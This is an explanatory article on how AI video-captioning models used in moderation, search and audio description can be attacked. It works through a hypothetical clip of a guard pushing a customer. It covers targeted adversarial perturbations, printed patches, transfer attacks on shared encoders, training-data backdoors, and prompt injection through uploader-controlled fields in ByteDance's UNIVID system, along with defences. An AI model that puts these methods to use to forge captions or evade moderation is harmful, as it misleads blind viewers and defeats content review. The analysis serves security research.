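# Security risks of video captioning systems in content moderation, accessibility and search

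## How video captions are made and who acts on them

A video caption is text that represents the content of a video. The word usually means the lines at the bottom of the screen that transcribe speech for people who cannot hear it, but a sentence describing the picture is also a caption. People used to write nearly all captions, but software now writes many of them, and other software acts on them. Moderation systems use captions to help determine which videos to take down, search engines use them to match videos to queries, and phones read them aloud to blind people. Anyone who can make a caption false can therefore change what happens to a video, or what people believe about it, without having to deceive anyone who watches it.

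### Speech captions and visual descriptions

A speech caption is a timed transcript of the speech in a video. A visual description is text about what the video shows. It is usually called audio description when it is read aloud for blind viewers. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, explains in *Making Audio and Video Media Accessible* that captions give deaf and hard-of-hearing people the speech and other sounds as text, while description gives blind people the visual information they need, including charts and speakers' names shown on screen.

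Description can reach the viewer through the speakers' own script or through a second version of the video with an extra voice. W3C's *Description of Visual Information* explains that it can also come from a separate text or audio file that the media player adds. Anyone who can replace that file can change what a blind viewer hears without altering the video itself. W3C also asks describers to generally cover all the text that appears in the picture, so a faithful description carries any words the uploader chose to display into the caption.

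Several parties can produce a video's captions. Uploaders can type speech captions themselves. YouTube also lets a channel's owner or manager invite subtitle editors, who can add and edit subtitles but cannot see the channel's revenue. YouTube's help page advises owners to invite only people they trust. If nobody types captions, a platform can add ones generated by speech recognition.

Visual descriptions often come from people with no role in the channel. YouDescribe is a free site where sighted volunteers describe YouTube videos for blind viewers. Volunteers can now write a description from scratch or correct a model's draft, according to Smith-Kettlewell Eye Research Institute's *YouDescribe Launches Two New Describer Interfaces for GAAD 2026* (2026). The drafts address a shortage of descriptions. The site has more than 3,000 active users, according to Dimock's *With this AI-driven tool,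 blind users can experience YouTube and TikTok videos*, but only a small fraction of the videos that people request have descriptions. A newer feature lets viewers pause a video and ask a question, which the system answers immediately. Presumably no volunteer checks the answer before the viewer hears it.

When a platform generates captions for its own moderation, nobody outside the platform edits them and usually nobody outside reads them. If the platform removes a video, the uploader may never learn which sentence in the caption led to the removal.

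### From frames to a sentence

A captioning model takes video frames and writes a description of what they show. Suppose it is given a one-minute clip that a bystander filmed at the entrance of a shop, where loud music covers the voices. In the clip, a guard pushes a customer, who falls.

At 30 frames a second, the one-minute shop clip has 1,800 frames. Most current systems select a small share of a video's frames, usually at even intervals, as Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) describe in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*. One test setting in *Rethinking Visual Token Compression for Video Large Language Models* (2026) gives the open model LLaVA-Video-7B 64 frames per video. For the shop clip, that is about one frame a second, and the model never receives the other 1,736 frames, or 96 per cent of the video. With 16 frames, the gap between chosen frames grows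 to about four seconds. The gap also grows with the length of the video once a system reaches its maximum number of frames. The model in *Penguin-VL* (2026), for example, then spreads a fixed number of frames evenly over the whole recording. If a push happens between two chosen frames, the model has no picture of it to describe, and Cao and colleagues built an attack that exploits this gap.

Other methods pick the frames that best match the user's question. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training-Free Inference Acceleration for Video Large Language Models* that such methods find more of the relevant evidence but need extra computation to score the frames. These methods also need a specific question, because a general instruction such as "describe this video" gives them little to match.

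An encoder, a neural network trained on images, then turns each chosen frame into P visual tokens. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a visual token as a list of continuous numbers. Each token roughly corresponds to one patch of the frame.

The next step reduces the P tokens of each frame to a smaller number P′, often by averaging neighbours. Cao and colleagues give the example of a grid of 14 by 14 tokens that shrinks to 7 by 7, which keeps 49 tokens out of 196. One reason for doing this is the limit B on how much input a language model accepts. If the user's instruction takes up L tokens, the total has to satisfy

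N · P′ + L ≤ B.

LLaVA-Video-7B keeps a grid of 13 by 13 tokens per frame, so 64 frames produce 64 × 169 = 10,816 visual tokens. That exceeds the limit of 8,192 that Cao and colleagues cite for GPT-4, but it is only a small part of the 256K that Wu and colleagues report for the newer Qwen3-VL. The limit is no longer much of an obstacle for short clips, but processing the tokens still takes time and computing power. Li and colleagues timed a model on 32 frames per video and found that one compression method cut the wait before the first word from 294 to 160 milliseconds on a standard benchmark, while accuracy fell only from 58.5 to 57.9 per cent. A platform that captions millions of videos therefore has good reason to use such compression. But the accuracy figures are averages over ordinary questions about ordinary videos, and Wu and colleagues warn that strong compression can remove brief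 events and small objects, which makes these convenient places to hide content from the model.

Another component, the projector, converts the remaining visual tokens into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The model then receives the visual tokens and the instruction as a single sequence. This helps explain why instructions hidden in a video's text can sometimes steer a model, which is known as indirect prompt injection.

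Finally the language model writes the caption one word at a time. (Strictly, it writes text tokens, which may be parts of words.) Let F stand for the visual tokens, Q for the instruction, and C for a caption of n words c₁, c₂, …, cₙ. The probability of the whole caption is the product

P(C | F, Q) = P(c₁ | F, Q) × P(c₂ | c₁, F, Q) × … × P(cₙ | c₁, …, cₙ₋₁, F, Q).

*LRCP* (2026) states this formula for image and video models in general. In *UNIVID*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it to train the captioning model behind a moderation system at ByteDance, which created TikTok.

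As an invented example, suppose the five factors in the formula are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the caption "A guard pushes a customer". Their product is about 0.086. For the false caption "A customer punches a guard", suppose they are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, which gives about 0.017. The true caption is five times as probable, and the difference comes entirely from the second and third words. An attacker who wants the false caption needs to change only the probabilities at those two positions, because the model already gives "guard" a high probability after "A customer punches a".

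None of the factors measures whether the sentence is true. Training makes the captions in the training set more probable, so the model's output also depends on who wrote them. At ByteDance, the model GPT-4o drafted much of the training material, and trained staff corrected it.

Speech recognition works in a similar way. Typically the software cuts the soundtrack into overlapping slices, a few hundredths of a second each, and measures how much energy each slice has at each pitch. A neural network turns the measurements into vectors, and a decoder produces probable words with their times. Because the decoder uses the surrounding words as well as the sound, it tends to replace an unclear word with a plausible one, and its mistakes can read as smoothly as its correct lines. A recogniser ordinarily processes the whole soundtrack, so a short remark is not lost between samples, as a short visual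 event can be. Noise and overlapping voices are a bigger problem. For the shop clip, the recogniser would probably produce a few words of the song that was playing, or nothing.

### One false sentence in three places

Suppose now that the caption of the shop clip comes out as "A customer punches a guard."

In a moderation filter, the sentence becomes one input to a score. The filter compares the score for violence with a threshold, and a punch raises the score more than a push would. The platform may then remove the clip or send it to a human reviewer. A reviewer who plays the video will see the mistake, but one who is working through a queue with only the caption may not. Removing the clip would be over-removal, meaning action against an acceptable video, and would also take down the bystander's evidence of what the guard did. A filter can combine the caption with other inputs, as ByteDance's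 does with the title and text found in the picture.

A search index uses the same sentence as a label. In its simplest form, it lists the videos that match each word, like the index of a book. W3C's *Accessible Media Concepts* notes that search engines can use captions and transcripts to locate information in media, and YouTube says it compares a query with a video's content as well as its title, tags and description. If an index relied on the false caption, the clip would appear in searches for attacks on guards and be harder to find in searches for guards who push customers. People who open the clip can see what happened, but their viewing may still entrench the error. YouTube also considers how long people watch a video after a given query, and viewers who keep watching because they are puzzled add to that time.

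A blind viewer's phone reads the caption aloud. Music covers the voices in the video, so the viewer can't check the caption against the soundtrack. The viewer can pause and ask who hit whom, but if the same model answers from the same frames, it may well repeat the mistake. No video has been removed or ranked differently, but the viewer now believes that the customer was the aggressor and may tell others so.

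A caption can also fail by leaving things out. "People stand at the entrance of a shop" is true of most of the minute but omits the incident. The filter would let the clip through, which might be right here but would be wrong if the guard had used a knife. The search index would contain no record of the incident, and the blind viewer would hear a description of a quiet scene.

### The threat model

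Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, which *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) defines as the assumptions about the attacker that people use to design and test a defence. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by whether the attack happens during training or after it. For captions, it also helps to specify the attacker's relationship to the video and what somebody does with the text afterwards.

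The uploader can change the most, namely the picture, sound, title and often the caption file. A re-poster can alter a copy of someone else's video but not the original. A caption contributor, such as an invited subtitle editor or a volunteer describer, can change only the text, which is enough for some purposes. A person being filmed can change only what the camera records, for instance by wearing a printed pattern or holding up a sign. Akhtar and colleagues call this a physical attack, as opposed to a digital one. A supplier of training data acts much earlier and may never touch the video in question. NIST calls tampering at that stage poisoning. An attacker who plants a hidden trigger during training needs control over both the training data and a later video that contains the trigger.

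What an attacker can do depends heavily on how much he knows about the system. In a white-box attack, he has full knowledge of it, including the model's internals, and can calculate how a small change to each pixel would shift the probability of each word. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2025 paper, calls such attacks unrealistic against most real systems because companies guard their models' parameters closely. According to NIST, the main reason to study them anyway is to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no inside knowledge and can at most send inputs to the model and observe the outputs. Some services return confidence scores, which the attacker can use to judge whether his changes are bringing him closer to his goal. A video platform may reveal only whether the upload stays up.

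A transfer attack requires neither inside knowledge of the target model nor queries to it. The attacker computes the change on a model he can inspect, such as a public one or a substitute he has trained, and then uses it against one he cannot. Akhtar and colleagues report that the same change can often fool several models. It is less clear whether it would make several models write the same chosen sentence, since a fooled model could write many other wrong captions. The attack may be easier if the models have similar designs. ByteDance's captioning model follows a published architecture and contains a publicly available language model, which gives an outsider a starting point for a substitute but does not show that an attack on the real system would succeed.

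Attacks also differ in what the attacker may change. The classic case is an adversarial perturbation, an alteration ρ to an image I that is too small for people to notice. Akhtar and colleagues write the condition as ‖ρ‖ < η, where ‖ρ‖ is the size of the alteration and η is the limit on it. The attack succeeds if the model's output for I + ρ is wrong or, in a targeted attack, if it is the wrong output the attacker chose beforehand. For a caption, the target may be a whole sentence or a single verb. The change does not have to be small, however. Cao and colleagues assumed an attacker who cannot query the model and who inserts material that viewers can plainly see. They counted the attack as successful when the model's text did not mention that material. An attacker must hide the change if he wants to deceive viewers as well as the software, but not if he wants to get a scene past a filter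 so that people will see it.

The table combines these elements. Its last column covers a hypothetical case in which the guard's employer wants the incident to look like an assault on his staff.

| Element | Possibilities | The shop clip |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's position | Uploader, re-poster, caption contributor, person being filmed, supplier of training data | The employer re-posts the bystander's clip |
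| Knowledge and query access | White-box; black-box with queries; black-box without queries, including transfer attacks | He cannot inspect the search engine's model and computes the change on a public one |
| What changes, and whether people would notice | Pixels or sound, slightly or openly; objects in front of the camera; caption text; training examples | Slight changes to pixels, which viewers overlook |
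| Effect sought | False statement, omission, injected instruction, false alarm | The false statement "A customer punches a guard" |
| Downstream decision | Remove, keep or review; list or rank; summarise; believe or repeat | The search engine lists the clip under attacks on guards |

A false alarm is a false statement meant to make a system act against a harmless video. An injected instruction is different because it may leave the description of the scene accurate but change what a later program does with it.

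### Why an attack costs more than an error

A wrong caption can be an ordinary error or the result of an attack, and its wording does not show which. In an attack, someone shapes the video, sound, text or training data to produce the caption. "A customer punches a guard" could come from an unlucky choice of frames or from months of work by the employer. A caption may omit a knife because the knife happened to appear only between sampled frames, or because someone timed it that way.

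A wrong caption may do the same damage to the person who hears it, or to the uploader who loses a video, whether it results from an accident or an attack. Over many videos, however, the expected damage differs. Suppose a model gets one caption in a hundred badly wrong. Most of those errors do little damage, such as calling a spaniel a beagle, and the expected damage per video is the error rate times the average damage from an error. An attacker chooses the video, so the expected damage from an attack is the attacker's success rate times the damage from the intended error in that video, which may be thousands of times the average.

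An attacker also chooses which error the system makes. In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make this point about models that choose among fixed answers about a text, such as which department should handle a complaint. They argue that an error rate measures how often a model is wrong, but not whether an outsider can make it give a specific wrong answer. They also observe that the text being judged routinely comes from the party the decision concerns. Their work is a preprint from a company that sells AI security, and it does not deal with video, but the reasoning also applies to moderation systems, which judge an upload by evidence the uploader has supplied.

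An attacker can improve his chances by posting more copies. If each altered copy of the shop clip has a one in ten chance of producing the false caption, and the employer posts twenty differently altered copies, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. This overstates his chances, because it treats the attempts as independent, and similar copies are likely to fail for similar reasons. He also has to find out which copy worked, which he can do on a search engine by typing in the query and looking at the results.

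## Making a captioning model write a chosen sentence

An employer who has a copy of the captioning model can run it on his own computer, calculate how each pixel of the shop clip affects the score of each word, and adjust the pixels until the model writes "A customer punches a guard". He doesn't need to post twenty altered versions and hope that one works. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) described a method of this kind for still images, named Show-and-Fool. Later researchers extended it to video and compared their own attacks with it.

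### How the calculation works

At each position in a caption, the model computes a raw score for every word in its vocabulary and then converts the scores into probabilities. In the simplest case it writes the word with the highest score. The attacker therefore needs every word of his sentence to outscore all its rivals at its own position, and he wants to achieve this with a small change to the picture. Show-and-Fool combines the two aims in one quantity, which a computer then makes as small as it can:

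‖ρ‖² + c · Σₜ max(−m, rₜ − sₜ).

The first term, ‖ρ‖², is the size of the change, measured as the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. In the second term, sₜ is the score of the target word at position t, and rₜ is the highest score of any other word there. The difference rₜ − sₜ is a penalty, which is positive while another word leads and negative once the target word leads. The penalty stops falling when the target word leads by the margin m, so the calculation concentrates on words that still lag. The constant c sets the weight of the word penalties relative to the size of the change.

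The employer wants the second word of the caption to be "customer", but the model would write "guard". If "guard" scores 2.5 and "customer" scores 2.0, which roughly matches the probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 in the earlier example, then with a margin of 1 the penalty for this word is 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5. The table uses invented numbers to show how two possible changes to the picture would affect this word.

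| Picture | "guard" | "customer" | Penalty | Size of change | Total if c = 1 | Total if c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Small change | 1.9 | 2.6 | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −6.7 |
| Larger change | 1.5 | 2.9 | −1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −9.2 |

Either change makes the model write "customer". In the last row the lead is 1.4, but the margin stops the penalty at −1.0. If c is 1, the small change has the lower total. If c is 10, the larger change does, because a larger lead now counts for more than a smaller change to the picture. Chen and colleagues searched for a value of c just high enough for the attack to succeed.

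The next word, "punches", has its own penalty, calculated as if the caption already began with "A customer". Getting "customer" right is of little use if the third word then comes out as "falls".

### Early results on still images

Chen and colleagues tried this on Show-and-Tell, a captioning model from 2015 that pairs an image-recognition network with a network that writes the words. They took 1,000 photographs from MSCOCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and gave each one an unrelated target caption. The model captioned a photograph of a stop sign at the side of a road, for example, as "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed." It wrote the target caption word for word for 95.8 per cent of the photographs, and when it did not, the caption was usually close to the target. Each photograph took about 38 seconds on one graphics card.

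The targets were captions that the model had written for other photographs, so it could produce all of them. This was a sensible way to test the method, but it made the task easier than the employer's. If the word "punches" rarely appeared in a model's training data, it might be much harder to make the model write it.

A looser version of the attack requires only that certain keywords appear somewhere in the caption, and it succeeded 96.0 to 97.5 per cent of the time. It would be risky for the employer, because the keywords "customer", "punches" and "guard" also fit "A guard punches a customer", which is worse for him than the truth. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, avoided this problem with a method that fixes chosen words at chosen positions and lets the model fill in the rest. They reported successful attacks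 on three captioning models of the same generation.

An attack's success depends on which part of the model it targets. Chen and colleagues used two standard attacks to make the image-recognition network mislabel pictures. Both attacks succeeded every time, but a word related to the wrong label appeared in the caption in only 34.5 per cent of cases with one attack and 22.4 per cent with the other. The part that writes the caption uses the list of numbers that the network computes just before choosing a label, not the label itself. *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* (Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on those numbers. The researchers altered one picture until its numbers resembled those of a second picture, and the language part then tended to describe the second picture. The attack requires no knowledge of the language part, which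 matters because many developers take their vision component from a public source and keep the rest private.

Show-and-Fool also worked to some extent on a model the attacker had not used to compute the changes. One altered bathroom photograph made Show-and-Tell write "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard", and a second model, Show-Attend-and-Tell, wrote "A man on a surfboard in the air" for the same file. The second model's captions scored 0.245 against the intended ones on a common measure of word overlap, where identical sentences score 1. For comparison, the two models' captions for the same unaltered photographs scored only 0.352 against each other. However, the changes that carried over best were about ten times as large as those needed for Show-and-Tell alone, and the two models shared their training data and the design of their vision network. Approximate wording may also be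 useless to the employer, whose lie depends on who hit whom.

### What changes with video

In *Adversarial Video Captioning*, Adari, Garcia and Butler (2019) extended the Show-and-Fool attack from images to video. They made a video captioning model, which they described as state of the art, produce captions with a cosine similarity of up to 0.981 to the ones they chose, without greatly reducing playback quality. They believed this was the first successful targeted attack on a video captioning model.

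Cosine similarity compares two sentences as lists of numbers, with a maximum score of 1, so 0.981 is very close. But 0.981 is the best result rather than the average, and sentences can score highly without matching exactly. If the numbers simply count words, "A guard pushes a customer" and "A customer pushes a guard" score 1. The result is good evidence that an attacker can steer a video caption, but weaker evidence that they can control every detail.

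Video makes the attacker's work harder in some ways. If the employer knows which frames of the shop clip the model will receive, he can alter only those. If he does not, he has to alter all 1,800, because the model may use any of them. The alterations also have to work together, because the model combines evidence from all the frames it receives, and a pattern that changes sharply between frames may show up as flicker.

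More frames also help the attacker, though. He can spread the change over many more pixels, so he can perhaps change each one less. And if most of the clip shows people standing about, he may need to counteract only the few frames that show the push.

Compression is another obstacle. Platforms commonly re-encode uploaded videos, often at several sizes, and compression saves space by discarding fine detail that viewers hardly notice. A faint adversarial perturbation consists of such detail, so the employer's file may produce the false caption on his own computer but an accurate one after the platform has processed it.

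### A printed patch in front of the camera

A person in the video can bring the alteration into the scene instead of editing the file. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *CAPatch*, designed a printed square to be worn on a jacket. It is visible, but people see only a colourful print. A hypothetical example is a burglar whose patch makes a surveillance system log a bird instead of a man opening a door.

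Some captioning models describe only the regions of a picture that an object detector selects, so the detector must select the patch. The patch must also hold the attention of the part of the model that writes the words, and push those words towards the target sentence. Zhang and colleagues found that too much attention spoils the result. For example, one patch produced "A bird is flying over a bird." They simulated printing, changes of light and odd angles while computing the pattern so that it would tolerate them. A patch computed this way works in many scenes, and the attacker never has to see the camera's pictures.

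They attacked three image captioning models to which they had white-box access. When they pasted the patch digitally into test photographs, the models wrote the target caption 80.1 per cent of the time on average. The rate depended heavily on the sentence and the model. One model wrote the target caption about a cat on a bench 98.4 per cent of the time, while another wrote the one about a pair of elephants only 41.7 per cent of the time.

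For the physical test, they printed a patch 30 centimetres square, designed to produce the caption "A bird is flying over a body of water." Four volunteers wore it while a phone recorded five seconds of video of each at several resolutions, with the patch filling about 5 per cent of the picture. One of the models then captioned the recordings. The success rate averaged 73.1 per cent across five resolutions. It was 90 per cent or more at 720p and above, but fell to about 69 per cent at 480p and about 17 per cent at 360p because the camera no longer captured the pattern in enough detail. With the phone's normal lens, the rate stayed above 80 per cent up to a distance of 2.9 metres.

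Removing a person from the caption was easier than adding a bird that wasn't in the video. A second measure counted the attack as successful if words such as "man" and "person" disappeared from the caption, and the success rate averaged 92.4 per cent. Removing those words would be enough for a guard who wanted to keep his push out of the record.

The test used real cameras and real movement, so it is stronger evidence than a test on an edited file. But the target was an image captioning model that described the recording frame by frame. A video language model processes many frames together, and the guard might be facing away from the camera in half of them.

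### Newer captioning models

Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) attacked a transformer called BLIP, an openly available model from the software company Salesforce. BLIP divides a picture into 577 patches. Parekh used 20 photographs to compute a single pattern covering seven patches, or 1.2 per cent of the picture, and placed it on 50 other photographs. BLIP wrote the intended term 94 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of term. For harmless words, the rate was 84 per cent with five patches and 52 per cent with three. Parekh also made the model write the kind of coded wording people use to get past keyword filters.

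If a pattern works on any picture, an attacker can compute it once and add it to every upload. The pattern may be visible, because the method allows large changes inside the seven patches, but a viewer might mistake them for dirt on the lens.

Every target caption was "a picture of a" followed by a single term, so Parekh overstates the results when he describes them as arbitrary captions. A caption apparently counted as a success if it contained the term, since one of his successful examples reads "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle", where the target was the bottle. The attack needs white-box access, and he did not test it on other models, video or printed patterns. The work is a preprint with placeholders for some authors' names in its reference list, so others need to repeat it before anyone relies on the exact percentages.

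Attackers can still make a more recent type of model write a whole chosen sentence. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked LLaVA, an open model that can discuss a picture as well as caption it. They chose 25 photographs and three target captions for each, and succeeded almost every time against the standard version of the model. They too had full access to the model and used still images. Nine years of progress in captioning have evidently not removed the weakness that Show-and-Fool exploited, at least for an attacker with full access.

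### Attacks computed on a shared vision encoder

The employer is unlikely to have the platform's model, but he may have part of it. Training a vision encoder is expensive, so many developers start from a published one. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Lu, Yu and colleagues studied how much damage an attacker can do with only the published encoder, without querying the finished system or knowing its task or training data. They call their method Transferable Video Attack.

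The method resembles that of Aafaq and colleagues, but instead of moving the encoder's output towards a target, it moves it as far as possible from the output for the original video. It changes each pixel value by at most about 3 per cent of the full range. It also disrupts the continuity between frames, which video models use to recognise motion.

The encoder's damaged output goes straight into the rest of the system if the developer left the encoder unchanged. If it was trained further, the attacker's copy no longer matches it and the attack loses some of its effect. Experiments on locating actions in long videos support this, but the difference was small, so retraining gave little protection. On a standard test, one system with an unchanged encoder fell from a score of 50.4 to 0.12, and another with a retrained encoder fell from 53.2 to 4.1.

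Lu and colleagues tested video language models with multiple-choice questions and measured the share of correct answers that their attack turned into wrong ones. On questions about which action a video shows, the attack overturned 71.9 per cent of correct answers from VideoLLaVA, 57.1 per cent from VideoChat2 and 76.1 per cent from LLaVA-NeXT. It overturned fewer on questions about the steps of a procedure, between 21 and 40 per cent. On a broader set of twenty tasks, it overturned 42.1 per cent of VideoLLaVA's correct answers, and even the weakest of the older attacks they tried overturned 15.8 per cent.

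They then tested two commercial models whose internals they could not inspect. They computed the change on SigLIP, a published encoder, and allowed it to be twice as large. It overturned 48.8 per cent of the correct answers about actions given by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3 per cent of those given by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. These results show that keeping a model's internals secret is not enough to stop a transfer attack. Both companies have since released newer models, and the attack may work better or worse on those.

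The attacker cannot choose which wrong caption the model writes, which is a crucial limitation for forgery. The altered shop clip might be captioned as a dance, a robbery or a man dropping his shopping. That would serve a guard who wants the caption to omit the push, and the same weakness matters for moderation verdicts and search results. But to get the sentence he wants, the employer would have to move the encoder's output towards a specific target, and the unknown language part would have to produce the intended sentence from it.

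### Triggers planted in training data

A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted in a model during training. The attacker adds examples in which a small mark, such as a coloured square in a corner, always appears with the caption he wants, so the model learns to connect the two. It then writes the planted caption whenever the mark appears, but describes ordinary videos correctly, so routine tests don't detect the backdoor. Parekh cites a 2023 demonstration by Sun and colleagues that image captioning models are open to such attacks. In use, the mark would resemble Parekh's seven-patch pattern, but the attacker never has to see the finished model. He has an opportunity when developers collect captioned videos from the open web. The opportunity is smaller if trained staff correct the captions, as they do at ByteDance, because a person who sees a street scene labelled as a bird over water would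 presumably fix it. A planted caption that is only slightly wrong would be harder to catch.

### From the laboratory to a platform

To place his sentence in a platform's index, the employer would need an attack that works on video, produces the caption he chose, requires no access to the model's internals, and survives the platform's compression. Published experiments have each met some of these four conditions. Malik and colleagues obtained chosen sentences from a modern model, but on still images and with full access. Adari and colleagues forced chosen captions on video, using a method that starts from white-box access. Lu and colleagues used altered videos against commercial models, but could not choose the answer. No published test appears to meet all four conditions, or to show a forged caption surviving a real platform's upload process.

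Lack of access to the model is probably the biggest of these barriers. When Zhang and colleagues computed a patch on one model and used it on others, it hid the people in 70.1 per cent of cases on average but produced the chosen sentence in only 31.3 per cent. They reported results only between models with the same kind of encoder because they expected little transfer otherwise. Like the commercial tests, their result suggests that an attacker who cannot inspect the model has a fair chance of spoiling its caption but a much smaller chance of dictating it. A success rate of 31.3 per cent is still useful to an attacker who can post many copies, though it was measured with short stock sentences on older models.

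The evidence on compression is indirect. Zhang and colleagues applied JPEG compression, the usual format for photographs, to pictures containing their patch. Strong compression weakened the attack, but it also made the captions of ordinary pictures worse. A bold printed pattern should survive compression better than a faint perturbation. An attacker can also allow for compression in advance, much as they allowed for printing, because video formats are public. Compression offers no protection if the platform captions the original upload before re-encoding it, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether it does.

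Random noise is harder for an attacker to anticipate. Malik and colleagues added it to each picture just before LLaVA processed it, which a platform could do without retraining anything. Caption quality under attack rose from almost nothing to a level comparable with that of specially hardened models, and captions for ordinary pictures hardly suffered. The noise helped because an adversarial picture depends on precise pixel values. On a scale where 1 means identical, the vision encoder's outputs for attacked and original pictures had a similarity of 0.53, which noise raised to 0.71. The defence still worked when the attacker knew about the noise and averaged over many noisy copies, but the researchers warn that it does not hold against an attacker who has full knowledge of it and adapts.

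### Hardened vision encoders and what they cost

A more thorough remedy is adversarial training, in which developers alter training pictures to mislead a network and then teach it the right answers for them. Malik and colleagues put several encoders trained this way into LLaVA and attacked each version with the strongest general attack they had, which aims to ruin the output rather than force a particular sentence. The table gives averages over two sets of captioned photographs and four sets of questions about pictures. The caption score measures agreement with human-written captions, and higher is better.

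| Vision encoder in LLaVA | Captions, ordinary pictures | Captions, attacked pictures | Answers, ordinary pictures | Answers, attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (CLIP) | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| CLIP, hardened afterwards (FARE) | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Hardened from the start on images with text | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with the rest of LLaVA also hardened | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

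The standard version of LLaVA is useless under this attack. The usual repair is to harden a finished encoder while keeping its output close to the original, but this recovers little and lowers performance on ordinary pictures by almost 13 points. An encoder hardened from the start, on a very large collection of images with accompanying text, does far better and loses only about 4 points. Adversarial training of the rest of LLaVA adds a little more protection but loses another 4 points. These hardened versions also resisted attempts to force a particular caption, which had succeeded against the standard version almost every time.

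Hardening the rest of the model does not make up for an unhardened encoder. When the researchers applied adversarial training to LLaVA with the standard encoder, its caption score on ordinary pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and it still scored zero under attack. A platform that wants this protection therefore has to replace the encoder, on which the rest of the model depends, and then train the other parts to work with the new one.

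Even the best version in the table loses more than half its caption score under attack, and the study did not test video. Hardening also reduces accuracy on ordinary material, partly where captions matter most. On questions that require the model to read text in a picture, accuracy fell from 42.9 to 39.0 per cent with the encoder that had been hardened from the start, before any further adversarial training. A platform would face this loss of accuracy on every video with a sign or a subtitle in it, but would benefit only on the few that somebody had altered.

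## ByteDance's moderation system built on generated captions

ByteDance runs a moderation system in which almost every later step uses the output of a captioning model called UNIVID. Yang and colleagues report that it processes all the videos uploaded to the company's "global-scale short-video platform", presumably TikTok, though they do not name it. Nobody appears to have published an attack on UNIVID, so the effects of a false caption inside the system can only be inferred from its published design, with at most some support from attacks on other models. The closest such attack is probably Parekh's seven-patch pattern, which worked on a much simpler model that captions still images.

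### Why ByteDance chose captions

UNIVID replaced more than 1,000 separate classifiers, each trained to detect violations of one policy. Reviewers can see from a classifier's score that a video may be violent, but not why. Engineers also had to retrain classifiers whenever a policy changed, and the advertising and recommendation teams could make little use of scores designed for another purpose.

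A reviewer can compare the caption with the video. One model can write captions that cover every policy, and other programs can store and reuse them. Yang and colleagues report that the change also freed 1,900 graphics processors.

Relying on one captioning model instead of 1,000 classifiers means that an attack on that model could work against every policy. It could also affect products that never used the old classifiers. This wider reach matters more than the smaller number of models, because a violent video never had to get past the classifiers for fraud or nudity.

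In tests, UNIVID was instructed to write a paragraph of at most 150 words about a video's main subjects, their actions and the background, with attention to anything that may break the platform's rules. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the caption describes a boxing match with adult content and a web link laid over part of the picture, then names the policy that the video may violate. An attacker who controlled the caption would therefore control a suggested verdict as well as the description.

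ByteDance had reasons not to buy captions from a commercial provider. Commercial models sometimes refuse to describe material that moderators need to know about, as they did in 12.9 per cent of cases in the company's tests. They also cost much more, at $3,444 per million videos for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and $4,830 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with about $180 for UNIVID.

TikTok removed 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, or about 0.5 per cent of uploads, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That implies roughly 380 million uploads a day. At the prices above, captioning them all would cost about $70,000 a day with UNIVID and $1.3 million with Gemini.

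### From upload to verdict

Every upload first goes through a risk filter. UNIVID writes a caption, and a network combines it with the title, the text visible in the picture and signals from small models that each specialise in one policy. The result is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole video. Let z stand for this embedding. For each policy k, another small network hₖ computes a score from z, and the filter marks the video as high-risk if

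hₖ(z) > τₖ

for at least one policy, where τₖ is that policy's threshold. All the scores come from the same z, so a false caption could affect any of them. High-risk videos go on to the next stage. The others presumably stay online unless a user reports them or a later check finds them.

With the caption "People stand at the entrance of a shop", the shop clip might never reach the model that makes the decision.

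That model is UNIVID-Lite, a smaller relative of UNIVID that ByteDance trained further on a million videos with human verdicts. It examines the video's frames and does not receive the caption. It writes either "Approve" or "Violation" and, for a violation, names the policy. If a forged caption made the filter flag a harmless cooking video, UNIVID-Lite could therefore still clear it. UNIVID-Lite does not check videos that the filter lets through, so in this design a caption that leaves out a violation is more dangerous than one that invents a violation.

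UNIVID-Lite also receives a text prompt to assess how severe any harmful content is. The prompt includes the region, the title, the uploader's nickname and profile text, a transcript of the speech and the text visible in the video. The uploader controls all of these except the region.

An uploader with no technical skill could title a video of a real assault "Rehearsal for our short film". Uploaders could also put instructions for the model in one of these fields, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Yang and colleagues don't report testing either attack. Training on a million examples that all end in a verdict may have made UNIVID-Lite less likely to follow other instructions, but nobody outside the company can check this.

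### Three past violations as precedents

Another version of the deciding model, UNIVID-RAG, looks for violations that UNIVID-Lite misses. It draws on a collection of about 100,000 past violations, each stored as a policy title and a short reason. Human moderators labelled the original cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro turned their labels into this standard format. One entry describes people riding on the outside of moving trucks.

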